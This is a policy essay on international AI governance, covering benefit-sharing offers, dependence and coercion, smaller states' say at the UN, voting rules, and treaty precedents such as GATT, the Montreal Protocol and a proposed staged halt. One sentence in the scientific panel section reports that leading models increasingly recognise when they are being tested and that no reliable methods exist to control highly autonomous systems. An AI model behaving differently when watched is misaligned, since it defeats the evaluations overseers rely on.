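Governments and international bodies are already offering AI benefits, mostly without asking for safety commitments in return. China has emphasised training for developing countries. In 2024 it promised to hold ten workshops and seminars by the end of 2025, and it has set up AI cooperation centres with the BRICS countries and with ASEAN. WAICO's planned capacity building may add to these offers.

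Training officials costs far less than supplying a national computing centre, and the courses can introduce them to Chinese products and technical standards. Even so, a ministry with two people working on AI may gain more from a third trained official than from a discount on software. A government should ask how many places it will get, who chooses the students, and whether they will learn to test models from any supplier.

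The United States has emphasised exports. President Trump ordered an export programme in July 2025 to sell complete packages of chips, data tools, models, security and applications. By July 2026 the programme had attracted 78 applications, three times as many as officials had expected, according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). Officials also warned that the Commerce and State departments lacked the staff for their growing commercial work.

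In November the Commerce Department chose 33 groups of companies, led by 19 firms that include Microsoft and IBM. Prokerala's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026) reports that the government will help the groups market their packages to foreign buyers but hasn't awarded them any contracts. The government was due to open a second route on 30 November, for groups that form around a particular deal and supply only what the buyer needs. That could suit a country that wants American chips but already has its own applications. Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026) adds that the chosen groups get priority when officials review their exports.

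Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, argue that the US government should use the programme to pursue its foreign policy aims instead of approving deals that companies would make anyway. Their criticism also applies to using the packages to recruit members. If a bank in Jakarta can already buy the same service at the same price, the package gives Indonesia no reason to join. Allies may get more, since a State Department programme reported in PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026) is meant to speed up trade in AI-related materials with them.

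The UN's offer is the most neutral and has the least certain funding. In 2025 the Secretary-General proposed a voluntary global fund for AI capacity building with an initial target of $1 billion to $3 billion. If the fund raised $3 billion and split it equally among the 118 states that had taken part in none of the major AI initiatives, each would get about $25 million. That could pay for a good testing and training centre for several years, but not for a frontier data centre. Because contributions would be voluntary, they could also end after a change of government in a donor country.

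Regional projects let states buy together. African governments meeting in Kigali in April 2025 called for a $60 billion AI fund combining public, private and charitable money. Cassava Technologies, an African company, has announced plans for data centres with Nvidia chips, first in South Africa and then in Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria. The United Arab Emirates promised $1 billion for AI projects in Africa in November 2025. A shared data centre could serve countries too small to use a whole one, if they can agree on where to put it and whose researchers get to use it first.

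| Source | Main offer | Who can get it | Chief weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Training and cooperation centres | Mainly developing states | May favour Chinese products |
| United States | Packages of chips, models and software | Buyers that Washington approves | Buyers still have to pay |
| United Nations | Proposed fund for capacity building | Developing states | Depends on voluntary money |
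| African projects | Shared data centres and investment | African states and companies | Large plans, with funding still to find |

Like the rival's offer of 2 in the ten-state game, all of these reduce what a government would lose by staying outside a safety agreement. An agreement can't easily outbid them all, but it can choose benefits that add to them. For example, a state with Chinese training and American software might still lack independent tests of both, which an agreement could provide.

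### Coercion, dependence and safety

Many governments will suspect that any benefit with conditions is a form of pressure. Dennis and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. A powerful state might restrict a technology that would otherwise spread through trade, then offer to lift the restriction in return for concessions. Or it might share a model generously, wait until another country's hospitals and tax offices rely on it, and then threaten to withdraw it.

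Dependence can give the provider leverage worth more than the original gift. Suppose model access is worth 8 to a state when it joins. Five years later, its ministries have built their services around the model, and losing it would leave the state 15 worse off. The provider could then demand concessions worth almost 15. This danger exists even if the provider meant well at the start, because a later government can make the threat.

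Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, argue that benefit-sharing organised by the United States or China will strengthen those countries' power and force others to choose between suppliers. They point to global health, where developing countries have provided genetic material for research but have usually failed to get a fair share of the resulting medicines. They want states such as India, with its huge market for AI companies, to use their bargaining power on behalf of others.

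This charge has considerable force against bilateral deals, but less against an agreement that lets members combine suppliers and have a say in the conditions. India may also use its bargaining power for itself first, so smaller states would still need written guarantees.

Defenders of conditions usually argue that benefits given to everyone do nothing for safety. The ten-state game supports this where a government can comply but prefers not to. If India could keep its computing time whether or not it stopped a dangerous release, the computing time would give it no reason to stop one. Without any conditions, recipients could also use shared computing to build the systems that worry everyone else.

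The case for making help conditional fails where a government is willing to comply but lacks the means. Training biosecurity staff in Ghana could prevent an accident even if Ghana has promised nothing, just as vaccinators in Somalia protected people far beyond its borders. Conditions would exclude the weakest states, which need the help most. Designers therefore have to know whether a state lacks money or motivation before deciding what to demand in return.

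A fair test of a condition is whether it leaves a state that refuses no worse off than if nobody had made the offer. Extra cloud time for members passes this test, because a state that refuses keeps everything it had. Nordhaus's tariff fails, and so does a new chip restriction that a government imposes to sell exemptions. A penalty might still be justified if an outsider's conduct threatened other states, but its supporters should defend it as a penalty and not call it benefit sharing.

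The condition should also concern the risk that comes with the benefit. Providers can reasonably require a country that receives powerful computing to let others check that nobody is using it to design pathogens. Requiring that country to vote with the provider at the UN would be much harder to justify. Monitoring is intrusive even when its purpose is sound, and Dennis and colleagues warn that it can undermine the independence that recipients wanted from the technology. Providers could make monitoring more acceptable by letting other members check the providers' data centres in the same way.

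Members can limit dependence through the terms of supply. Suppose Ghana joins an agreement that gives its hospitals access to a frontier model. The agreement could require a provider to give 12 months' notice before withdrawing for political reasons, but let it block a dangerous use immediately. Ghana could also keep a tested open-weight model on its own computers as a less capable backup, so that the hospitals could keep working. The provider would still have some influence over Ghana, but it could not threaten to shut down the hospitals' systems overnight.

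## Giving poorer and smaller states a real say

Ghana is more likely to get 12 months' notice in a supply agreement if its officials help write the text. Inclusion in a negotiation has four levels, each of which an outsider can test for, and a government can reach one without reaching the next.

| Level | Test | The UN's AI process so far |
|---|---|---|
| Being invited | The government receives the invitation and papers in time to choose and brief a delegate | All 193 member states could come to Geneva in July 2026, and 163 sent delegations |
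| Speaking | Its delegate speaks or files a statement while the text can still change | Governments spoke in Geneva and could send written comments beforehand |
| Shaping the text | Somebody comparing drafts can find a change that the government asked for | Words about developing countries entered the 2025 resolution between two drafts |
| Carrying out the result | A year later, a named official is doing what the text requires | Too early to judge |

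A state that liked the first draft would fail the third test even though it had lost nothing, so the test works best on points where a government has publicly asked for a change.

### How the UN chose its scientific panel

On 26 August 2025 the General Assembly created two bodies for civilian AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who assess the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting where governments and others discuss it. The resolution passed by consensus, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

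Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations. Their 24 June draft (United Nations, 2025) asked the Secretary-General to choose members for their expertise and for geographic and gender balance. Their 17 July draft also asked him to consider candidates from countries at varying levels of technological development, "including from developing countries". The final resolution kept those words and allowed no more than two members of any one nationality.

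The addition matches the call by the G77 and China's spokesman for the "full inclusion of developing countries", but the drafts don't identify which government proposed it. Developing countries as a group probably passed the third test, but these documents don't show whether Ghana or Fiji did individually.

CADE, an alliance of civil-society groups, reports in *UN chief submits list of experts for new global AI scientific panel* that more than 2,600 people applied for the 40 places. The table compares each group's share of the places with the share it would have if places were divided in proportion to the number of states. It counts the United States and Türkiye in the Western group.

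| UN regional group | States | Panel members | Seats if divided by number of states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 8 | 11 |
| Asia-Pacific | 54 | 10 | 11 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 3 | 5 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 33 | 4 | 7 |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 15 | 6 |

The Western group has two and a half times its proportional share of seats, and Latin America and the Caribbean have a little over half of theirs. A scientific body has good reason not to divide seats proportionally, because AI researchers are spread very unevenly. The count also goes by members' nationality rather than where they work. Adji Bousso Dieng, the member from Senegal, teaches at Princeton, and Rita Orji, from Nigeria, works at a Canadian university. They may know their home countries' problems very well, but their membership doesn't mean that researchers at laboratories in Dakar or Lagos have gained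 a say.

In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the Secretary-General's list by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States had demanded a recorded vote, and its delegate called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and Ukraine's delegate objected to the Russian expert's links with state institutions. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, Newsday reports.

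Another 72 members cast no recorded vote. Some may have had nobody in the room. Members formally have equal votes, but a state can lose its vote if it falls two years behind with its UN contributions, which some governments struggle to pay. At the same meeting, the Assembly noted that Ghana, Togo, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines had paid enough to get back under that limit.

### What the panel reported

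The panel first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July. A comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026). Its members held over 60 online meetings under two co-chairs, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China has 15%, and all other countries together have 10%. American institutions produced 59 notable models in 2025, Chinese ones 35, and the rest of the world 13. Most governments, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models.

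The panel's main conclusion for smaller states is that access to AI doesn't give a country influence over it. A government that relies on foreign models and cloud services may lose practical control over their standards and safeguards. The members suggest creating regional AI safety institutes, posting technical staff to regulators, and forming coalitions to pool computing, data and money.

Safety tests in English would miss some problems. Between seven and nine million people speak Tigrinya, mainly in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. In one study the panel cites, machine translation turned a Tigrinya sentence about intravenous antibiotics into one about intravenous insecticides. Models also produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data. A safety agreement that required tests only in English and Chinese would protect speakers of these languages less than its text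 implied.

On frontier AI, the panel warns that there are no reliable methods yet for controlling highly autonomous systems, and that leading models increasingly recognise when they're being tested. It doesn't recommend particular rules, because its mandate is to inform policy without prescribing it. The mandate also excludes military AI.

Germany, Japan, Spain and a private foundation, the Omidyar Network Fund, gave the panel money or staff. The panel's members have promised to take no instructions from any government, so these gifts did not necessarily influence the findings. But the panel depends on a few donors, and a poorer state that wants a special study of, say, farming in the Sahel may need one of them to pay for it.

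### The Global Dialogue, from Geneva to New York

The General Assembly's president chose ambassadors from El Salvador and Estonia to run the first Dialogue. The Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* describes the choice as an effort to move influence away from the usual Western governments. ITU reports that the organisers held regional, thematic and online consultations from January 2026.

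Delegations from 163 countries met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, alongside more than 1,000 organisations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists a two-hour plenary for governments on the first morning. That is enough time for 40 three-minute speeches, but one from each country would take just over eight hours. Most governments therefore had to make their points in the thematic sessions or in writing.

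The meeting did not negotiate a declaration. Instead, the co-chairs published an 18-page summary on 8 September. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces the four points on which they saw views converging:

- AI can do a great deal for development, provided countries build capacity as well as gaining access.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills persist, and closing them needs sustained investment.
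- Governments must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, at every stage of AI's development and use.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring them together.

The third point has less support than the others. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), from the blog of the European Journal of International Law, found no reference to human rights in the statements by Japan, Türkiye or the G77 and China, although the EU, Australia and Uruguay did mention human rights. Access to technology came up much more widely, which suggests it would be the easier subject for a first common commitment.

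Views also still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", according to the co-chairs. Governments have thus agreed that the gaps matter, but not on who should pay to close them or which body should be in charge. In its statement *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the South Centre, a research organisation of developing countries, asked for financing and measurable progress.

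The second Dialogue meets in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with co-chairs from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), the co-chairs must also hold talks at which governments agree "common understandings" on the priorities for international AI governance. The results will go to the September 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 UN agreement that led to both the Dialogue and the IISP-AI.

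Those talks will be harder than Geneva, because diplomats will have to accept or reject specific wording. They must decide how many priorities to name, whether to include limits on dangerous systems as well as help with access, and whether any priority gets a budget and a responsible body. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) describes the tension between breadth and depth. The November committee vote of 79 to 57 on the UN's role in civilian AI suggests that agreement on institutions is a long way off. Publishing each draft with the name of the government behind every change would at least show who shaped the outcome.

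### One proposal under four voting rules

A small state's influence over a text depends heavily on what happens when members disagree. Suppose an AI testing fund has 18 members. The United States, China and six other rich states are contributors, and the other ten members are recipients. If votes are based on contributions, the United States has 30 of the 100 votes, China has 20, the other six contributors have 5 each, and the ten recipients have 2 each.

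Kenya proposes spending a fifth of the budget on a testing centre in Nairobi. All ten recipients support it, as do China and two other contributors. The United States and the remaining four contributors vote against it.

| Rule | What the proposal needs | Result | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | No objection | Fails | Any one member |
| One state, one vote | 12 of 18 members | Passes with 13 | Any seven members |
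| Weighted votes | 75 of 100 votes | Fails with 50 | The United States alone, but not all ten recipients together |
| Double majority | 12 members, including 5 contributors and 6 recipients | Fails, with only 3 contributors | Four contributors, five recipients or any seven members |

In practice, consensus protects Kenya less than the United States, because a large power can object on its own more comfortably than a government that depends on other members for aid. Consensus can also conceal opposition. The United States let the 2025 resolution on the scientific panel pass without a vote, then voted against the panel's members six months later.

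Under **one state, one vote**, Kenya gets its centre. But if contributions match the weighted votes, the five outvoted members provide half the money, and they could cut their payments the following year. This rule suits decisions that members can carry out without the losing side, such as choosing a chair or asking for a study.

**Weighted votes** keep the contributors involved by letting them decide. At the International Monetary Fund, for example, the most important decisions need 85% of the votes, so the United States, with about 16.5%, can block them alone. Recipients would have good reason to see a fund run this way as belonging to the contributors.

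**A double majority** requires support from both groups of countries. The committee that runs the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund has seven members from developing countries and seven from other countries. If it can't reach consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes cast, including a majority in each group. When all 14 members vote, a decision needs ten votes, with at least four from each group, so any four members of one group can block it.

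In the example, Kenya could halve the cost of its centre and win over two more of the smaller contributors. The proposal would then have 15 members in favour, including five of the eight contributors, and would pass a double majority despite American opposition. Under weighted voting, it would have only 60 of the 75 votes it needed. The double majority gives recipients a veto and gives everyone a reason to bargain with the states in the middle.

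Founders would have to decide which states belong to which group. China counts as a developing country under the Montreal Protocol, but in an AI fund it could be one of the largest providers. Founders should group states by their role in the fund and set a date to review the grouping, because a recipient may later become a provider.

Small states could not use a voting rule to make the United States or China stop training frontier AI models, since either country could leave. Founders could require both countries' consent for such limits and use a double majority for decisions on budgets, places on training programmes and access to computing. Governments considering WAICO should check whether it separates these decisions in the same way once they can see its voting terms.

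### Seats without staff

A vote is of limited use to a government that has nobody able to judge proposals. In *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, Okolo and Raji (2026) trace this lack of expertise to problems with schools, universities and infrastructure. Their term "Global Majority" covers much the same countries as "Global South", but stresses economic marginalisation and the treatment of people there as ethnic minorities. They argue that the states and companies with the most resources write the rules, which then protect their lead.

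Okolo and Raji cite an estimate that 42% of top AI researchers move abroad, and report that only 27% of people in low-income countries use the internet. By July 2025, 13 African countries had published AI strategies or draft policies. Okolo and Raji call for more training and research capacity, a redistribution of resources, and meaningful participation in international rule-making.

Wider participation might change which risks a treaty covers. The EU's AI Act sorts systems by how much risk they pose, while the African Union's 2024 strategy sorts risks into four kinds, including environmental harm and threats to African values. Okolo and Raji connect the environmental concerns to Africa's experience of pollution from mining and oil. A treaty drafted only from the European model might therefore barely cover electronic waste or the water that data centres use.

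The description of Western dominance fits the writing of AI rules better than the technology itself. China holds 69.7% of AI patents and the United States 14.2%, according to the same source. Developing states that want a say have to get it from Beijing as well as from Washington and Brussels.

Cai and Guan (2026), in *The Differentiated Global South*, go further and argue that inclusive governance depends on "not seats at the table but capability provision". Their report, from Fudan University in Shanghai, divides developing states by what they can do and what they want:

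| Type | Examples | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| Development first | Most African Union members | Using AI for development goals |
| Rule balancing | ASEAN | Adapting outside rules on safety and compliance |
| Sovereignty shaping | India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates | Control over their own technology and regulation |
| External embedding | Pacific and Caribbean island states | Working through regional and global bodies |

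One proposal assumes that poorer and smaller states will cooperate on particular subjects, such as affordable computing or data in local languages, instead of acting as one bloc. It calls for a special fund, mutual recognition of testing tools, and contract terms that keep countries free to change suppliers. Under this proposal, a state is included when it can evaluate a model, regulate what its ministries buy, build datasets and get computing power.

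The argument is persuasive about the fourth level of inclusion but unconvincing when it ranks providing capability above giving states seats. Whoever provides the capability decides who receives it and on what terms, unless recipients have votes. Ranking provision first also suits China, which can offer a lot of training and technology. And states can have influence without technical strength. Small island states produce almost no greenhouse gases and have few climate scientists, yet they led the campaign that put a 1.5°C goal into the 2015 Paris Agreement. A designer should fund capability and share out votes at the same time, because each makes the other more useful.

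### The cost of being in the room

The largest missions to the UN in New York have more than 100 staff, while some of the smallest have only a handful of diplomats to cover all six of the General Assembly's main committees. The figure of 163 delegations in Geneva doesn't reflect such differences in size, because a lone diplomat and a minister with a dozen advisers each count as one delegation.

A state with only one delegate in Geneva had to miss either the session on AI's opportunities and social effects or the one on closing AI divides, because they ran at the same time on the first afternoon. The United Nations call for volunteers also required any state that wanted to chair a thematic session to put forward a minister or someone of similar rank, and a small government may not be able to spare such a person for the trip.

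The full calendar of AI meetings is even harder for poorer states to afford. Between February and July 2026, a government could have sent officials to the AI summit in New Delhi, the military AI summit in A Coruña, two meetings in Geneva and the founding of WAICO in Shanghai. If each trip cost $5,000 a person, sending two people to all five would cost $50,000, enough to pay an official's salary for several years in many poor countries.

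Language is another, less visible obstacle. The UN interprets its formal meetings into six languages, but diplomats usually settle the wording of a text in small informal groups that work in English. Portuguese, the official language of Mozambique, is not one of the six, so a Mozambican delegate works in a foreign language even in formal meetings.

These obstacles are easy to observe, but their effect on the final text is much harder to measure, since a state may also stay silent because it agrees or has decided to focus on trade or debt.

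### Remedies, and how each can become a show

**Regional groups** let one delegate speak for many states. The 15 members of the Caribbean Community, for instance, could divide the parallel sessions among themselves and agree on a position beforehand. But the group's largest member may write that position, and a joint statement can leave out what some members care about. Uruguay, which spoke for the G77 in February 2026, referred to human rights law in its own Geneva statement, while the G77's statement didn't mention human rights. Groups should let members add separate views without treating it as disloyalty.

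**Pooled experts** would advise several governments as one technical team. Small island states did this in the early climate talks, when lawyers from a London organisation advised their delegations. A shared AI team could tell ministers in Fiji and Samoa what a clause on model testing would require. The states' participation is only for show when a donor or AI company chooses the experts and delegates read out their scripts. The governments should hire and dismiss the team themselves, and each should have at least one official who can explain its position without help.

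**Funding delegates** is the most familiar remedy. The UN pays for up to five representatives of each of the least developed countries to travel to the General Assembly's regular session. The trust fund of the Codex Alimentarius, the international body for food standards, began in 2003 by helping officials from poorer countries attend meetings. From 2016, its second phase concentrated on building the national committees and expertise that let countries prepare for those meetings. An AI fund could start by supporting this kind of preparation. Because sending a different person to each meeting would mainly raise attendance, the fund should pay for the same official over two or three years, including time to consult ministries at home.

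**Rotating chairs** can have real power because a chair decides the order of business and often writes the first draft. El Salvador in 2026 and Saint Kitts and Nevis in 2027 each share the Global Dialogue's chair with a richer OECD member. Sharing may give the smaller state's mission support, or it may leave that mission running meetings while others write the drafts. Funding for a chair should therefore cover its own drafting staff. An observer could then check whether the chair's draft differed from the secretariat's and whether those differences remained in the final text.

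### Whose voice a government carries

Giving governments an equal say could still leave most people without one. In the UN General Assembly, Tuvalu, with around 10,000 people, has the same vote as India, with more than 1.4 billion. A government that uses AI to watch its critics is also unlikely to represent them when the Assembly discusses surveillance. The moral argument for inclusion rests on the claims of the people the rules affect, and giving their governments a vote only partly satisfies those claims.

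CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* calls for bans on biometric mass surveillance and social scoring, and for human-rights checks throughout AI's production and use. The bans aren't among the four points on which the co-chairs saw governments converging.

But leaving a government out doesn't give its people a voice either. If Uganda had no vote on a testing fund, Ugandan patients would depend on other countries' governments. The objection is a reason to add people to the process, as the International Labour Organization has done since 1919. Each member country sends four delegates to its yearly conference, two from the government, one representing employers and one representing workers, and each delegate votes separately. The conference has adopted binding treaties this way, and workers' delegates have sometimes voted against their own governments.

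An AI agreement could borrow the idea for subjects that affect identifiable groups, such as the people who label training data. Governments would try to nominate friendly organisations, as some have done at the labour conference, where a credentials committee hears complaints about such nominations. Separate votes would also deter states such as China and Saudi Arabia, which don't allow independent trade unions, so they might not suit an incident channel that needs as many members as possible. For a narrow technical agreement, founders could ask only that each government publish its position before the talks, take written comments from its public, and report afterwards which comments it had used.

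## Growing from a few members to many

An agreement usually demands less when more governments must accept it at the start. Suppose five states want a common level of strictness for testing frontier models. Their preferred levels are 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, and none will accept a stricter level than it prefers. If all five must agree at the start, the level is 2.

Now suppose that only the two strictest states negotiate. They settle on 8, and the other three can later accept that level or stay out. A state gains b from membership and loses 1 for each step above its preferred level. The state that wants 6 joins if b is greater than 2, the state that wants 4 if b is greater than 4, and the state that wants 2 only if b is greater than 6. At b = 7, all five end up at 8, although they could never have negotiated that level together.

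Whether the level stays at 8 depends on the voting rule. Under majority rule, it stays at 8 when there are four members, because only two want a lower level. Once a fifth state joins, three of the five can vote to cut the level to 6. If a cut needs four of the five votes, the level stays at 8.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made this case for starting small in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998). They assumed that states differ in how much cooperation they want, that members set policy by vote, and that every member follows the same policy. Under these assumptions, if the founders admit the keenest states first and the others later, the group can reach a deeper agreement than if all of them had joined at the start.

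Michael Gilligan replied in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004) that the conflict comes largely from assuming that all members adopt the same policy. If members can take on different duties, a reluctant state can join without anyone else doing less. The table compares the possibilities, counting a state that stays out as 0.

| How the five states proceed | Level each follows | Total | Lowest |
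|---|---|---|---|
| All agree on one level at the start | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 10 | 2 |
| Two set 8 and the others stay out | 8, 8, 0, 0, 0 | 16 | 0 |
| Each accepts its own duty | 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 | 30 | 2 |
| Two set 8 and the others accept it later | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 40 | 8 |

Giving members different duties works well when the total matters, as with incident reports, and doesn't require a large membership benefit. For a weakest-link problem, such as the release of dangerous biological tools, it works no better than the weak common text, because the lowest level is 2 in both cases.

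The states that most want strict AI rules may not be the ones that build frontier models, and neither side of this debate solves that problem. If a state that wants strict rules has no frontier developer and a state that wants weak rules has most of them, a club of the keenest states could adopt excellent rules that cover almost no frontier models.

### Four routes

| Route | What founders can get early | Main danger |
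|---|---|---|
| Two powers first | Limits on the largest developers | Other states reject a text they didn't write |
| A club that admits others | Demanding rules among willing states | An essential state never joins |
| A universal framework with stricter protocols later | Wide membership and agreed procedures | The strict protocols never follow |
| Regional agreements that converge | Rules suited to local needs | The regions' rules don't fit together |

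The case for starting with two powers is that they can act on what they control. The Finnish Institute of International Affairs (FIIA) describes mutual risk reduction as a pragmatic way for great powers to start regulating AI safety. The incident channel between Washington and Beijing is a small step of this kind.

A framework convention is a treaty that sets out shared aims, meetings and procedures and leaves firm limits to later treaties called protocols. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a proposal from the Canadian think tank Centre for International Governance Innovation, argues that governments can't manage some AI risks or share AI's benefits fairly through national policy alone.

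Regional treaties banning nuclear weapons are an encouraging precedent for regional AI agreements. Latin American states signed one in 1967, and states in the South Pacific, Southeast Asia, Africa and Central Asia signed others between 1985 and 2006. The five treaties cover more than 100 states and all rely on IAEA inspections, which made their rules compatible. But no member has nuclear weapons, and regional AI agreements could likewise cover most users of AI without covering any of its leading developers.

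Norway will make frontier AI safety its main priority when it chairs Nordic-Baltic cooperation on digital policy in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). The Nordic and Baltic countries could agree on a common testing method fairly quickly, and other regions could copy it if it also worked in their languages.

### From 23 trading states to 166

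Twenty-three states signed the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) in October 1947, each attaching its own list of maximum tariffs. With some exceptions, each also had to give all members the best terms it gave to any country. Outsiders had no right to those terms, so each new member increased the disadvantage of staying out.

An applicant to GATT normally had to negotiate tariff cuts and win the approval of two-thirds of the members. A former colony could join without negotiating if the colonial power had applied the agreement to its territory and sponsored its membership. Dozens joined this way, and GATT had 128 members by the end of 1994.

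Commitments under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) became deeper as its membership grew. The main members' average tariffs fell from about 22% in 1947 to less than 5% after the talks that ended in 1994. Gilligan's argument fits this period well, because many developing members cut their own tariffs very little and didn't stop the others from going further. In 1979 some members also wrote separate codes, on subjects such as subsidies and technical standards, that the rest could ignore.

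The World Trade Organization (WTO) replaced this arrangement in January 1995, and its members had to accept nearly all of its agreements as a package. The old GATT ended a year later, so a member that refused the package would have lost its existing trade rights. Developing states took on many new duties at once, including following rules on patents.

The WTO had 166 members by 2024, but its negotiations have slowed greatly. Governments began a broad round of talks in Doha in 2001 and never finished it. Since 1995 they have completed only two new trade agreements for the whole membership, on customs procedures and fishing subsidies. The WTO normally decides by consensus, so each new member adds another possible veto.

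Late applicants also found it harder to join than the founders had. China was one of the 23 founders, but the Nationalist government, by then in Taiwan, withdrew in 1950. Beijing asked to return in 1986 but didn't join the WTO until December 2001, and some of its terms were stricter than those for existing members. Russia applied in 1993 and joined in 2012. If an AI club made India wait that long, India would probably build or join something else in the meantime.

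### From a framework to limits on chemicals

Governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer in March 1985, and fewer than 30 states signed it. They agreed to cooperate on research and exchange information but didn't limit any chemical. Two months later, British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica.

On 16 September 1987, 24 states and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required members to halve their use of the main ozone-damaging chemicals by the end of the century. It could take effect only after at least 11 states that together accounted for at least two-thirds of world consumption of these chemicals in 1986 had ratified it. Small users therefore could not start without the large ones, and most states could not block the protocol alone. It took effect on 1 January 1989 with 29 states and the European Community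 as members.

The Vienna Convention and its Montreal Protocol, which protect the ozone layer, had every UN member by 2009 and now have 198 parties. The protocol's trade penalties and its fund for developing states helped bring in reluctant states. Governments also made the protocol much stricter as membership grew, agreeing in 1990 to replace the original 50% cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out.

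They could do this quickly because the protocol lets members tighten the limits on a listed chemical by vote. The vote requires a two-thirds majority that includes majorities of both developing and developed states, and the result binds all members. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which is slower and binds only the states that ratify it. An AI agreement could use a similar vote to update a list of dangerous-capability tests and an amendment to regulate a new kind of system.

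The dates of these treaties only partly support the common argument that a broad framework should come first and strict rules later. The Vienna Convention took effect in September 1988, a year after negotiators had finished the Montreal Protocol, and most states joined the convention after the protocol had set limits. The convention gave scientists and diplomats a place to work without needing every state to join.

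The UN climate convention of 1992 followed the same plan and has about as many parties. Its members never agreed on a voting rule for substantive decisions, so they work by consensus and, unlike the ozone treaty's members, cannot tighten limits over objections. The founders of an AI framework should therefore settle how members will adopt and change protocols before they invite everyone to join.

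### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and its holdouts

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty began with identical drafts that two rivals, the United States and the Soviet Union, submitted to an 18-nation disarmament committee in Geneva in August 1967. Other governments then won changes. Mexico and others pressed for firmer promises on peaceful technology and disarmament. The two powers had wanted a treaty of unlimited duration, but the final text set a term of 25 years, with the option of a review every five.

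Sixty-two states signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on 1 July 1968. It took effect in March 1970, after the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and 40 other states had ratified it. China and France, which the treaty also allowed to keep nuclear weapons, joined only in 1992. In 1995 members extended the treaty indefinitely.

| Agreement | Early membership | Later membership | How duties differ |
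|---|---|---|---|
| GATT, then the WTO | 23 in 1947 | 128 in 1994; 166 in 2024 | Each member has its own tariff limits |
| Montreal Protocol | 24 states and the European Community in 1987 | 198 | Developing states got longer to comply |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 62 signatories in 1968 | 191 | Five states may keep nuclear weapons |

The total of 191 includes North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003 and later tested nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three are nuclear-armed, though Israel doesn't confirm it. South Sudan, independent since 2011, hasn't joined either, but it has no nuclear weapons programme. Almost every state therefore belongs to the treaty, except for several that it most needed to restrain.

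India objects that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty discriminates. The treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, and India's first test came in 1974. India would therefore have to give up its weapons to join, while the United States and China can keep theirs as members. Because the date is fixed, later nuclear powers have no way to join on terms they would accept. An AI agreement that let the countries now leading in AI keep what they had already built could create the same problem.

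### A staged halt led by the United States and China

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that studies risks from advanced AI, drafted an agreement in November 2025 that would also begin with two rival powers. Its pathway from present policy to a worldwide halt is hypothetical, and they accept that governments do not yet have the political will for it.

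The MIRI Technical Governance Team recommends starting with transparency and confidence-building, then developing ways to verify limits, and establishing commitments gradually. Europe moved in a similar order, from voluntary notices to compulsory inspections, though MIRI's plan would need to move much faster.

| Group | When it would enter | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| United States and China | At the start | First seats on the executive council; much of the early cost of monitoring |
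| States with many AI chips or a vital part of the supply chain | Early | Trade and technology as inducements; sanctions or visa bans if these fail |
| Smaller and poorer states | Mostly later | Shared computing, technical help and lower costs |
| States that stay out | Not yet members | No advanced chips or chipmaking equipment; limits on trade in AI services |

The early members would pay for much of the monitoring while many states had not yet joined and still needed to be monitored. MIRI expects that small countries would otherwise hesitate to join, because monitoring would be expensive relative to the size of their economies and they have less intelligence capacity of their own. This is a sensible reason to let them join later, but it doesn't justify leaving them out of the drafting.

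Members would also forbid their citizens and companies to fund, teach or equip banned research anywhere. If any state, member or not, seemed to be moving towards superintelligence, the coalition could progress from sanctions to cyber operations and finally to seizing or disabling hardware. MIRI argues that an outsider's stock of chips would shrink as the chips wore out and became obsolete. If China, the United States and their close allies all joined, no other country could easily make replacements.

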